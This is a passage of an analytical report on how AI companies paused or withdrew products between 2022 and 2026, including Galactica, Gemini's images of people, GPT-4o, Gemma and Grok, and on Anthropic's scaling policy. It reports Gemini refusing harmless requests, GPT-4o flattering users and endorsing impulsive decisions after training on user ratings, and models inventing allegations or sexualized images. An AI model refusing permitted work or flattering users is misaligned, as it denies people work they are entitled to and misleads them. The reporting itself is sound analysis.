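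Any effect on Meta's share price was too small to distinguish from the stock's other movements that autumn. The shares closed on 17 November a little over 2% below their close on 14 November, the day before the launch, while the S&P 500 ended almost level. Meta was worth about $300 billion, so the gap of two percentage points comes to around $6 billion. But the shares had moved much more than that in the preceding weeks. They lost about a quarter of their value in a day in late October after poor results, then rose by about 5% on 9 November, when Meta announced 11,000 layoffs (about 13% of its staff), and by 10% the next day, when good inflation figures lifted the whole market. Investors were worrying about Meta's costs and its spending on virtual reality, and had little reason to care about a free research demo.

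The damage to Meta's reputation is easier to see, though nobody has put a figure on it. In January 2023 Fortune described Galactica as "woefully biased and uninformed" and suggested that its failure helped explain why Meta had since said so little about bringing generative AI into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. A year after the launch, VentureBeat still called it "the doomed model". Most of this damage came from the fault and Meta's claims for the product, since examples of the fault were already circulating when the demo closed. The withdrawal may have added to the damage by confirming that the critics were right. LeCun's tweet cannot have helped, since Vice, VentureBeat and Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) all quoted it.

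Members of the team later accepted part of the blame. In a statement that Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Taylor wrote that eight people had done work that took roughly ten times as many at other companies. He said they were overstretched and released "a base model without checks", trusting that four warnings about false output would be enough. But he told Lambert that the criticism was overblown, and that the launch had been a gamble by a small team that wanted to be first. Pineau said that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations. She also described the release as low-key, though the website presented Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe".

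Taylor stayed at Meta after the withdrawal and worked on its next family of language models, Llama. De Freitas and Shazeer, by contrast, had left Google over its refusals.

### From Galactica to Llama

Meta announced the first of these models, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, 14 weeks after closing the Galactica demo. If Meta lost any technical lead by withdrawing Galactica, the loss was small. This time Meta offered no public demo, and researchers had to fill in a form to get the model. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". Pineau said that Meta had learned from Galactica to manage its releases and to publish a guide to responsible use with each model.

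Their accounts are direct evidence that Galactica influenced the release of LLaMA, but LeCun's makes the form sound newer than it was. In May 2022, six months before Galactica, Meta had also made researchers apply for OPT-175B, its largest language model at the time. Fast Company Middle East reported that the company had often resisted releasing AI for fear of lawsuits and public anger, and Taylor recalled that its leaders had refused to let Papers with Code host other people's models over legal risk. Galactica looks like a brief exception to Meta's usual caution, to which the company then returned.

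The restriction lasted about a week before someone posted a link to LLaMA's parameters on the message board 4chan. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, which companies could use commercially, as Latent Space reported. LeCun said that the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's and followed a "big internal debate", according to Business Insider. Neither he nor Pineau attributed the decision to Galactica. The leak may have weakened the case for restrictions by showing how easily they failed, but this is an inference from the order of events. ChatGPT had also changed the market by July, and giving a model away was an obvious strategy for a company that was behind its competitors and did not sell access to a model.

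Lambert inferred, more generously, that the Galactica affair forced Meta to take language models seriously. Taylor confirmed that language models had not been a company priority before. But ChatGPT appeared within two weeks and forced every large technology company to take them seriously, so it is impossible to tell how much Galactica contributed.

### Why ChatGPT fared better

ChatGPT also stated falsehoods confidently, but OpenAI left it online. This makes it the closest comparison to Galactica, though the two products differed in several ways that could explain why people received them differently.

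One difference was what the companies promised. OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers and that this would be hard to fix. Galactica's website also had warnings, but alongside claims that the model could organize scientific knowledge. Shane thought the real offence was that Meta had presented Galactica as a model that worked when it had the same flaws as its competitors.

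Meta's claims about Galactica also determined who tested it. Meta had invited scientists, who could immediately recognize an invented paper in their own field and who take false citations seriously. ChatGPT's users often wanted a poem, a draft email or a piece of code, where mistakes mattered less or were easier to notice.

Taylor gives much of the credit for ChatGPT's success to its chat interface. A reply in a conversation invites a follow-up question, whereas Galactica produced what looked like finished articles. But a chat interface was not enough for BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released in August 2022, which also made offensive and untrue statements and never became popular. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, and Galactica had no such training. Taylor doubts that this training would have saved Galactica, given Meta's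 reputation, but it would probably have prevented some of the outputs that embarrassed the company most.

LeCun and Taylor both believe that people judged Meta more harshly because of its size and its past. Taylor mentioned the lasting anger over Facebook's part in the 2016 US election. BlenderBot's reception fits this explanation, though BlenderBot was also a much weaker product than ChatGPT. But Microsoft was larger than Meta, and its chatbot-assisted Bing got a warm welcome in February 2023 despite errors in the first demonstration, so a large company could evidently release an unreliable chatbot without having to withdraw it. Meta's promises, and the expertise of the people it made them to, explain the speed of the backlash better than its size does. ChatGPT's popularity probably owed more to its usefulness for many other things.

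## Google's pause of Gemini's images of people, 2024

In February 2024, after its Gemini chatbot caused an outcry, Google switched off the chatbot's ability to make pictures of people and left everything else running. This was a narrower step than Meta's closure of its entire Galactica demo. Two trading days after the pause, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $80 billion of market value in a single day. The fall came too late to be a simple reaction to the pause, though headlines linked the two. Alphabet's shares recovered months before the feature came back.

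### The two tuning faults

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the start of February 2024, about a week before renaming it Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) dates the renaming to 8 February. The image feature used Imagen 2, a separate Google model that generates images from written descriptions.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's account of the trouble in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Earlier image generators had produced violent and sexual pictures and had depicted real people, and Google tuned Gemini to avoid this. Google also tuned it to show a range of people, because Gemini had users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see the same ethnicity every time.

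The tuning for variety did not account for requests where variety was inappropriate. Users who asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States got pictures of people of colour, and Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported similar pictures of colonial figures and the pope. The second fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that the model became far more cautious over time than Google had intended, and that it refused some harmless requests as if they were sensitive. When Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini refused, citing harmful stereotypes, according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. Another user met the same refusal but got a picture of a Black family. Both faults came from attempts to avoid giving offence, but they offended many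 people.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, why the model had become more cautious, or why nobody had caught the problem before launch. Asking for a picture of the Founding Fathers seems an obvious test for such a feature. He promised "extensive testing" before Google let Gemini generate images of people again, which suggests that the testing before launch had been inadequate.

### What Google switched off, and for how long

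Complaints spread on social media on Wednesday 21 February. Elon Musk, who owns the rival AI company xAI, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". On Thursday morning Google announced that it would pause Gemini's images of people and release an improved version "soon". Raghavan gave his explanation on Friday.

On Monday 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on Tuesday and called the faulty responses "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public (2024), he promised structural changes, better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

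Google could switch off images of people in a morning, but took six months to repair the feature. It announced their return on 28 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024), 188 days after the pause. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the pictures now came from a newer model, Imagen 3, and went first to paying users who wrote in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any pictures of minors. It also said that it had improved its evaluations and red-teaming, much as Pichai had promised. Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had underestimated the delay by about five months.

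Google paused only Gemini's pictures of people, though some outlets, including Nairametrics (2024), reported that it had taken its whole image service offline. Gemini went on answering questions and drawing other subjects, and Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine and its underlying models. Google therefore lost very little direct revenue, if any. Some users who wanted a portrait must have gone to a competitor, but nobody outside Google knows how many stayed there.

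### How much value Alphabet lost

Reports at the time put Alphabet's loss at $70 billion, $80 billion, $90 billion or $96.9 billion. The time of day and the length of the period measured account for more of the gap than the class of share does. Alphabet lists two classes, Class A (ticker GOOGL), which carries votes, and Class C (GOOG), which does not. On Monday 26 February, Class A fell by 4.44% to $137.57, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). Class C fell by 4.5% to $138.75, but Nairametrics printed those figures beside the Class A ticker. The choice of class explains the different closing prices, but changes the loss by only about $1 billion.

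- The $80 billion figure is the loss for Monday alone. It comes from a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished, and it agrees with the closing prices, since 4.44% of $1.80 trillion is $79.9 billion.
- The $70 billion figure dates from Monday's trading session. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* reported that the shares had fallen by as much as 4.4% and that Alphabet had lost "more than $70 billion". This was a cautious minimum, because a fall of 4.4% came to about $79 billion. Fox Business repeated it beside Monday's closing price.
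- The $90 billion figure, which Nairametrics took from Forbes, also refers to Monday and looks too high. A fall of 4.5% costs $90 billion only if the company is worth $2 trillion, and Alphabet was worth about $1.8 trillion. Even at the lowest price of the day, the loss was about $82 billion.
- The $96.9 billion figure covers a longer period, from Thursday's close to the close on Wednesday 28 February. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* took it from Dow Jones data, which showed Alphabet's value falling from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion.

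Over that longer period Fox Business gave a fall of 5.4% for Alphabet, 0.3% for the S&P 500 and 0.6% for the Nasdaq Composite, an index with a heavier weighting of technology companies. Subtracting the market's return, the event-study shortcut, gives:

against the S&P 500: −5.4% − (−0.3%) = −5.1%, or about $92 billion

against the Nasdaq: −5.4% − (−0.6%) = −4.8%, or about $86 billion

So the wider market accounts for only $5 billion to $11 billion of the $96.9 billion loss. If anything, the adjusted loss is slightly too small, because Alphabet belongs to both indexes and its fall lowered them both. Newser's *Bumble Tumbles, Bitcoin Surges* (2024) listed Alphabet among the stocks that weighed most on the market that Wednesday.

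Fox Business described this as the loss since Google paused the feature. Because the figure is counted from Thursday's close, it leaves out the day of the announcement. The total also doesn't show how unevenly the loss fell across the following days.

| Date | News | Alphabet, Class A | S&P 500 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 Feb | Google announces the pause | +1.1% | +2.1% | −1.0 |
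| Fri 23 Feb | Raghavan explains the faults | −0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1 |
| Mon 26 Feb | Hassabis expects a return within weeks | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0 |
| Tue 27 Feb | Pichai writes to staff | +1.0% | +0.2% | +0.8 |
| Wed 28 Feb | The press reports Pichai's memo | −1.8% | −0.2% | −1.6 |

Monday's difference of 4.0 points comes to about $73 billion. In the 20 trading days before the pause, Alphabet's daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2%, leaving out 31 January, when the shares plunged after an earnings report. Monday's abnormal return was more than three times that, too large to be ordinary variation. With 31 January included, the standard deviation rises to 2.1% and Monday's return falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Leaving that day out is reasonable, since Alphabet published no results on 26 February, but a robust finding shouldn't depend so much on a single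 day. A longer estimation window would help to settle the question.

Alphabet's shares fell on Monday by a larger percentage than those of any other S&P 500 company worth more than $50 billion, Nairametrics reported. The index itself slipped by only 0.4%, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024), so investors were worried about something specific to Alphabet.

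### What investors were reacting to

The main evidence for blaming the pause itself is the order of events. Google announced the pause on Thursday morning, and investors had most of a trading day to respond. Alphabet's shares rose that day, but by one percentage point less than the S&P 500, a shortfall worth about $18 billion. However, strong results from the chipmaker Nvidia had set off a rally that lifted the whole index, and an advertising company could easily lag behind on such a day. Thursday was also the first full day on which investors knew about the faulty pictures. The pause alone could have caused a small loss, no change, or even a small gain that the bad news about the pictures outweighed.

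The pictures had been circulating since Wednesday, so if the fault caused Monday's fall, investors must have learned something new about it over the weekend, and they may have. Raghavan's post on Friday confirmed that the problem was real and warned that he could not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results. The complaints had also spread from pictures to text. When asked whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk had had the worse influence on history, Gemini did not choose, and its answer to the question of whether paedophilia was wrong described the issue as "multifaceted". Google had not paused Gemini's text answers, so any worry they caused investors was about a part of the product that was still running.

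The political dispute helped the story reach many people who don't follow AI. Nairametrics suggested that it could damage Google's standing with part of the population. Political anger would matter to shareholders mainly if it drove away users or advertisers, and there was little sign of that yet. Google still handled about 91% of the world's searches, according to the Statista estimate in TechCentral's copy of the Bloomberg article.

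Analysts worried about search. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned on the Monday that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI", just as new AI features were about to change how they searched. Tom Graff, chief investment officer at the investment firm Facet, called the prospect of Alphabet falling behind in AI "a clear and present danger". Investors had held such doubts for some time. Six days before the pause, S&P Global (2024) noted that Meta's valuation relative to its earnings had overtaken Alphabet's.

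Investors' fears for Google's search business can explain the size of the loss, but the missing pictures cannot. Alphabet's shares were trading at about 19 times the profits that analysts expected for the next year, so a loss of $73 billion corresponds to about $3.8 billion less profit every year. A free feature for drawing people could not have earned anything like that, whereas search was expected to bring in nearly $200 billion of revenue in 2024. If investors believed that losing its dominance in search would halve Alphabet's value, raising their estimate of that risk by only eight percentage points would justify a fall of 4%.

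An analyst could have offered this explanation for almost any fall in Alphabet's shares after the launch of ChatGPT, and it doesn't explain why the fear grew on that particular Monday. Most likely, investors took the pictures and the text answers as evidence about Google's competence. A year after the error in its advertisement for Bard, the company had again released an AI product with a fault that ordinary users found within days or weeks. Microsoft's AI products had caused controversies too, but Bloomberg's article argued that these hurt Microsoft's shares less because the company had little to lose in search, where Bing had only about 3.4% of the market.

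The fall was large, but Alphabet's shares had fallen further less than four weeks earlier. They dropped by 7.5% on 31 January, after what Star Herald (2024) described as concerning trends in advertising revenue. The S&P 500 fell by 1.6% that day, so Alphabet trailed the index by 5.9 points, compared with 4.0 on Monday. News about advertising, which funded the rest of the company, moved the price more than the Gemini controversy did.

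### The recovery

Alphabet's shares kept falling into March. Its Class A shares closed at $131.40 on 6 March, 8.8% below their close on the day of the pause. That was their lowest close of 2024, according to Convex's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*. By 15 March they had recovered about three-quarters of that loss, closing at $141.18.

On Monday 18 March, Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks to build Gemini into the iPhone. Axios' *Apple, Google stocks jump on reported talks of iPhone/Gemini AI partnership* (2024) linked that day's jump in Apple's and Alphabet's shares to the report. Alphabet closed 4.6% higher at $147.68, which was 2.5% above its close of $144.09 on 22 February. The S&P 500 had gained a little over 1% in the same period, so Alphabet had also made up its loss relative to the market, 25 days after Google announced the pause.

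Alphabet gained about $80 billion in value that day, as much as it had lost on 26 February, on little firm news. CUInsight's *Apple in talks to let Google’s Gemini power iPhone AI features* noted that the two companies had not settled the terms and that Apple had recently talked to OpenAI as well. Investors were evidently ready to raise or lower Alphabet's value by tens of billions of dollars on any hint about its place in AI.

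Google did not restore images of people for another five months. Alphabet's shares recovered before the feature returned and before Google set a date for it, which suggests that the missing feature was not why investors had cut the company's value. Investors may have come to expect a repair within the few weeks Hassabis had estimated, but the price stayed up in late March, when that time was running out.

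Alphabet's shares then rose on other news. In April Google presented its AI model as ready for business use at a conference for its cloud-computing customers, and Communications Today's *Alphabet heads toward $2 trillion with investors cheering AI moves* reported growing optimism about its strategy. Shameen's *Can Google get its mojo back?* noted that the shares reached a record high on 9 April and remarked on traders' short memories. On 26 April they rose by 10%, and Alphabet closed above $2 trillion for the first time. The Edge Malaysia attributed that rise to strong results in cloud computing, the company's first dividend and a plan to buy back $70 billion of its own shares. The one-day gain of almost $200 billion was more than twice the loss of 26 February. Because none of this news concerned pictures of people, the later prices cannot show that the pause did no harm, only that any harm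 was small compared with Alphabet's other business.

### Gemini against ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026

The number of people using Gemini rose quickly after the pause. Google said the app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 650 million that October and more than 750 million by the end of the year. ChatGPT remained well ahead. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, which includes people who open the app only once that month.

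The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbot websites rose from about 6% in January 2025 to a little over 20% a year later, while ChatGPT's fell from about 87% to about 65%. These estimates leave out phone apps and the AI answers within Google's search results, so they probably understate how many people were using Google's models.

Google caught up with its rivals in quality sooner than in number of users. In November 2025, *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described Gemini 3 as the "current state of the art", and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said he was giving up ChatGPT for it. Alphabet was then worth $3.82 trillion, and LexisNexis' *Google-parent Alphabet races toward $4 trillion valuation as AI-fueled gains accelerate* called the change in investors'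 opinion a "striking reversal". By the end of April 2026, Alphabet's value had reached $4.4 trillion, twice what it had been a year earlier, according to *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings* (Liedtke, 2026).

It is hard to find a lasting effect of the 2024 pause in any of this. It may have affected Apple's choice of chatbot partner. Apple chose OpenAI first, in June 2024, and turned to Gemini only in January 2026. The episode may have hurt Google's chances in the first decision, but ChatGPT was also much better known. Within Google, the pause led to stricter limits on images of people and, if Pichai kept his word, a more careful launch process.

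The effect of Google's late start in chatbots is easier to see than the effect of the pause. At the end of 2025, Google still had fewer chatbot users than OpenAI, even though its model was as good as any on the market and it could promote the chatbot through its search engine. Many people had formed the habit of using ChatGPT before Google released a chatbot, and a better model did not immediately change that. It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the late start, since OpenAI also kept improving its product, but six months without images of people can explain very little of it.

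Investors have continued to punish Alphabet for signs of weakness in AI. Its shares closed about 5% lower one day in June 2026 as investors reacted to the departures of Shazeer and Jumper, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. In July they fell by 4.5% during trading on reports that Google had delayed its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, by several months because it fell short of Google's expectations, particularly in coding. StockStory (2026) noted that rivals had just released more competitive models. The delay again came with bad news about the product, so the 4.5% fall doesn't measure the effect of the delay alone. Investors also reacted badly to the cost of keeping up. A week later the shares lost more than 7% when Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year to as much as $205 billion, even though its cloud revenue had grown by 82%, Fortune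 (2026) reported.

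## Rollbacks and removals of AI products, 2025 and early 2026

Between January 2025 and February 2026, Apple, OpenAI, Google and xAI each removed or restricted an AI product. No measured financial loss is clearly attributable to any of these steps, so Alphabet's share-price fall after the 2024 Gemini pause was not typical. Only Apple and Google can be compared directly with that case, because OpenAI and xAI had no listed shares. The strongest reaction came from users, when OpenAI removed a model that many of them preferred to its replacement.

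### Apple's news summaries and Google's Gemma

In late 2024 Apple began using AI to condense iPhone notifications, and some of the summaries changed the meaning of news alerts. One, under the BBC's name, said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December. Apple at first promised only clearer labels, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. On 16 January 2025 it switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, AP reported. Apple called them "temporarily unavailable" in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. iPhone owners could read the original alerts until the summaries returned in September, nearly eight months later.

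Apple's shares fell by 4% that Thursday, a loss of more than $140 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 slipped by 0.2%. The gap of 3.8 points almost matches Alphabet's on its worst day after the Gemini pause. But Apple's fall can't be attributed to the summaries, because investors had also just learned that the company had lost its lead in China's smartphone market, which matters far more to its profits than an optional feature on its newest phones.

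Google took Gemma off AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to the company that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Google said it removed Gemma from the site "to prevent confusion", because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions, a use Google had never intended. VentureBeat dates the announcement to 31 October 2025, while the copy in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* is dated 1 November, probably because of time zones. Google gave no date for Gemma's return.

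After the removal, developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and existing copies kept working. Alphabet's shares rose by about 1% on the next trading day, and any loss to Google from the removal was too small to see.

The removal did not satisfy Blackburn either. Google had told her that such errors were unavoidable in language models and that taking Gemma off AI Studio was enough. Blackburn (2025) rejected both points and wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. That figure probably counts downloads, not people, but it supports her objection that removing Gemma from one website did not fix the model. Two days later, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn publicized the dispute again in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

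### xAI's limits on Grok

Users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026). On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. DW reports that the aim was to prevent abuse by anonymous users. Subscribers could still produce such images, and the restriction may have led some users to subscribe.

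Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X on 12 January, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. X blocked new images only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the editing ban was not yet working.

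No measured effect on Grok's users or revenue is known. SpaceX bought xAI the next month at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what outside investors thought. The inquiry was a setback, but the images prompted it, and it began before the wider limits.

### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 was the quickest of these steps. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

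OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users who tried it before launch and seemed to like it.

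The rollback caused no visible loss of users or revenue. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and the company expected 700 million by August. This growth could hide a small loss, but users always had a working model, and they already knew the earlier version. The lasting drawback was probably slower development, since OpenAI said it would now block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

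### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no notice period, and old conversations reopened in a version of GPT-5, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Developers could still use the older models through the API. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to make the product simpler, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

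Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction to GPT-4o's removal the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore the model for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August everyone on a paid plan had it by default, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

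The anger was partly about the loss of the withdrawn model and partly about GPT-5's problems on launch day. Altman admitted in a post, which Willison reproduced, that the system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer each question had failed for part of that day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Attachment to GPT-4o was a large part of the protest against its removal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. Some people had named their chatbot and wrote about its removal as a death. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese users expressing similar grief. But the posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest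 hashtag are bound to care more than the average user.

Lai also tested whether the lack of choice contributed to the protest. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no such language. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving the old model available for a while.

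Later events complicate that conclusion. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time users had 15 days' notice, and OpenAI had made the model's successors warmer in response to their complaints. Yet *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that protest under the hashtag peaked around the retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. By then the campaign was organized, and 6,270 accounts had written an average of ten posts each, so the volume doesn't prove that more people were upset than in August.

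### Whether users left

The protest was much more visible than any loss of customers. According to Futurism, Altman said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day and that API revenue had roughly doubled within 48 hours of GPT-5's launch. The revenue figure is little evidence of the removal's effect, because developers still had access to GPT-4o. ChatGPT's weekly audience still grew by about 100 million between August and October, according to figures in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

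Other data look worse for OpenAI. Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* used a panel of mobile users and found that ChatGPT's daily audience stopped growing in early September 2025, while people spent less time in the app. According to Epoch AI, monthly users grew 5% for ChatGPT and about 30% for Gemini between August and November. Anger over the removal of GPT-4o may have contributed, but the plateau began weeks after paying users got the model back. Fortune (2026) reported that Pichai credited Gemini 3 with helping Google's app grow.

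Users' attachment to GPT-4o may have limited OpenAI's losses as well as causing the protest. Lai found few accounts of users moving to a competitor, and argues that users saw their companions as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. No rival could offer GPT-4o, but complaining to OpenAI had brought it back once, which gave users a reason to stay until the model's final retirement.

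Some subscribers cancelled in February, according to Entrepreneur, and over 21,000 people signed a petition, but there is no reliable count of cancellations. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 800,000 people out of 800 million. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, or about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The true loss was probably much smaller, although this estimate leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally and assumes that every subscriber paid $20 a month, when some paid $200.

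The percentage also makes the model look less popular than it was among those who could use it, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o after August. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Anger over the removal of GPT-4o has lasted longer than most product disputes. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, found the campaign to save the model still active in October 2026, eight months after its removal. One supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's parameters so that others could run it, arguing that if the company considered the model too old to keep, it should not consider it too valuable to release.

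OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome a drop in GPT-4o use. Days before the first removal, it had acknowledged that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It did not give this as the reason for the removal, and the protesters mostly saw the model's warmth as its main virtue. When a company withdraws a chatbot because people depend on it too much, the most dependent users will probably object most strongly.

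### How the cases compare

| Case | Scope | Duration | Substitute | Observed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries, January 2025 | One category of notifications | Nearly eight months | The original alerts | None attributable; other news explains the share fall better |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | One version of a model | Permanent; the rollback took about a day | The previous version | None found |
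| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One of eight models removed from ChatGPT | Days for paying users, permanent for free users | GPT-5 | Mass protest and a reversal; no clear loss of users |
| Gemma, November 2025 | One website for developers | No return date given | The API and downloaded copies | Continued political pressure; no share fall |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Image tools for free users, then some images of real people | No end date given | Other companies' image tools | Inquiry into the fault; no measured loss of users |
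| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Same model, with several others, in ChatGPT | Permanent | GPT-5.2, or older versions through the API | Protest and some cancellations, number unknown |

These cases suggest that a company can usually remove a small part of its AI service without a visible financial penalty if it offers customers a close substitute. Almost every case involved both a small removal and a close substitute, so these cases can't show how much each mattered.

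The seriousness of a fault was a poor guide to how users reacted. In product recalls, shareholders lost the most when the defects were most dangerous. Among these AI products, regulators responded to Grok's fault, but the largest user protest followed the removal of GPT-4o, which its admirers did not consider faulty. Customers seem to react to what they lose, so a company that switched off a popular model because of a danger its users could not see might face similar anger.

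The sample probably omits pauses that the public never noticed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it had made several major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. If it had spotted the flattery within an hour and restored the old version, few people outside the company would have known. Companies must sometimes do this successfully, and those cases likely go unreported because they cause so little trouble.

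## How competition changed the labs' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Most of the companies described so far stopped a product after users had found something wrong with it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop before a dangerous model could do any harm. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would put it behind less careful rivals and leave the world less safe. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. None of the three had much experience of pausing to help them judge what they would lose by it.

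### The if-then rule

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the central sentence of the first version, in which the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. The policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model's abilities determined which level applied.

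1. Anthropic tests whether a new model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make such a weapon.
2. If it could, or if Anthropic can't rule it out, the model needs the ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that scan requests and answers for weapons content, and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.
3. If the safeguards are ready, Anthropic can release the model. If they aren't, it delays the release and stops training more capable models until they are.

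In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, so it applied its ASL-3 standard. The safeguards were ready, and the company did not pause. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had met the standard alone and "at reasonable costs".

The next levels looked much harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that most people understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed such protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down enough to have a similar effect.

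He also thought that the prospect of a pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Staff knew that declaring a model too capable could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it wasn't, although he believes that nobody made an unreasonable call. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted when announcing the decision that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. One would expect pressure to matter more when a test is subjective, but that doesn't prove that it affected this decision.

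### Exceptions for careless rivals

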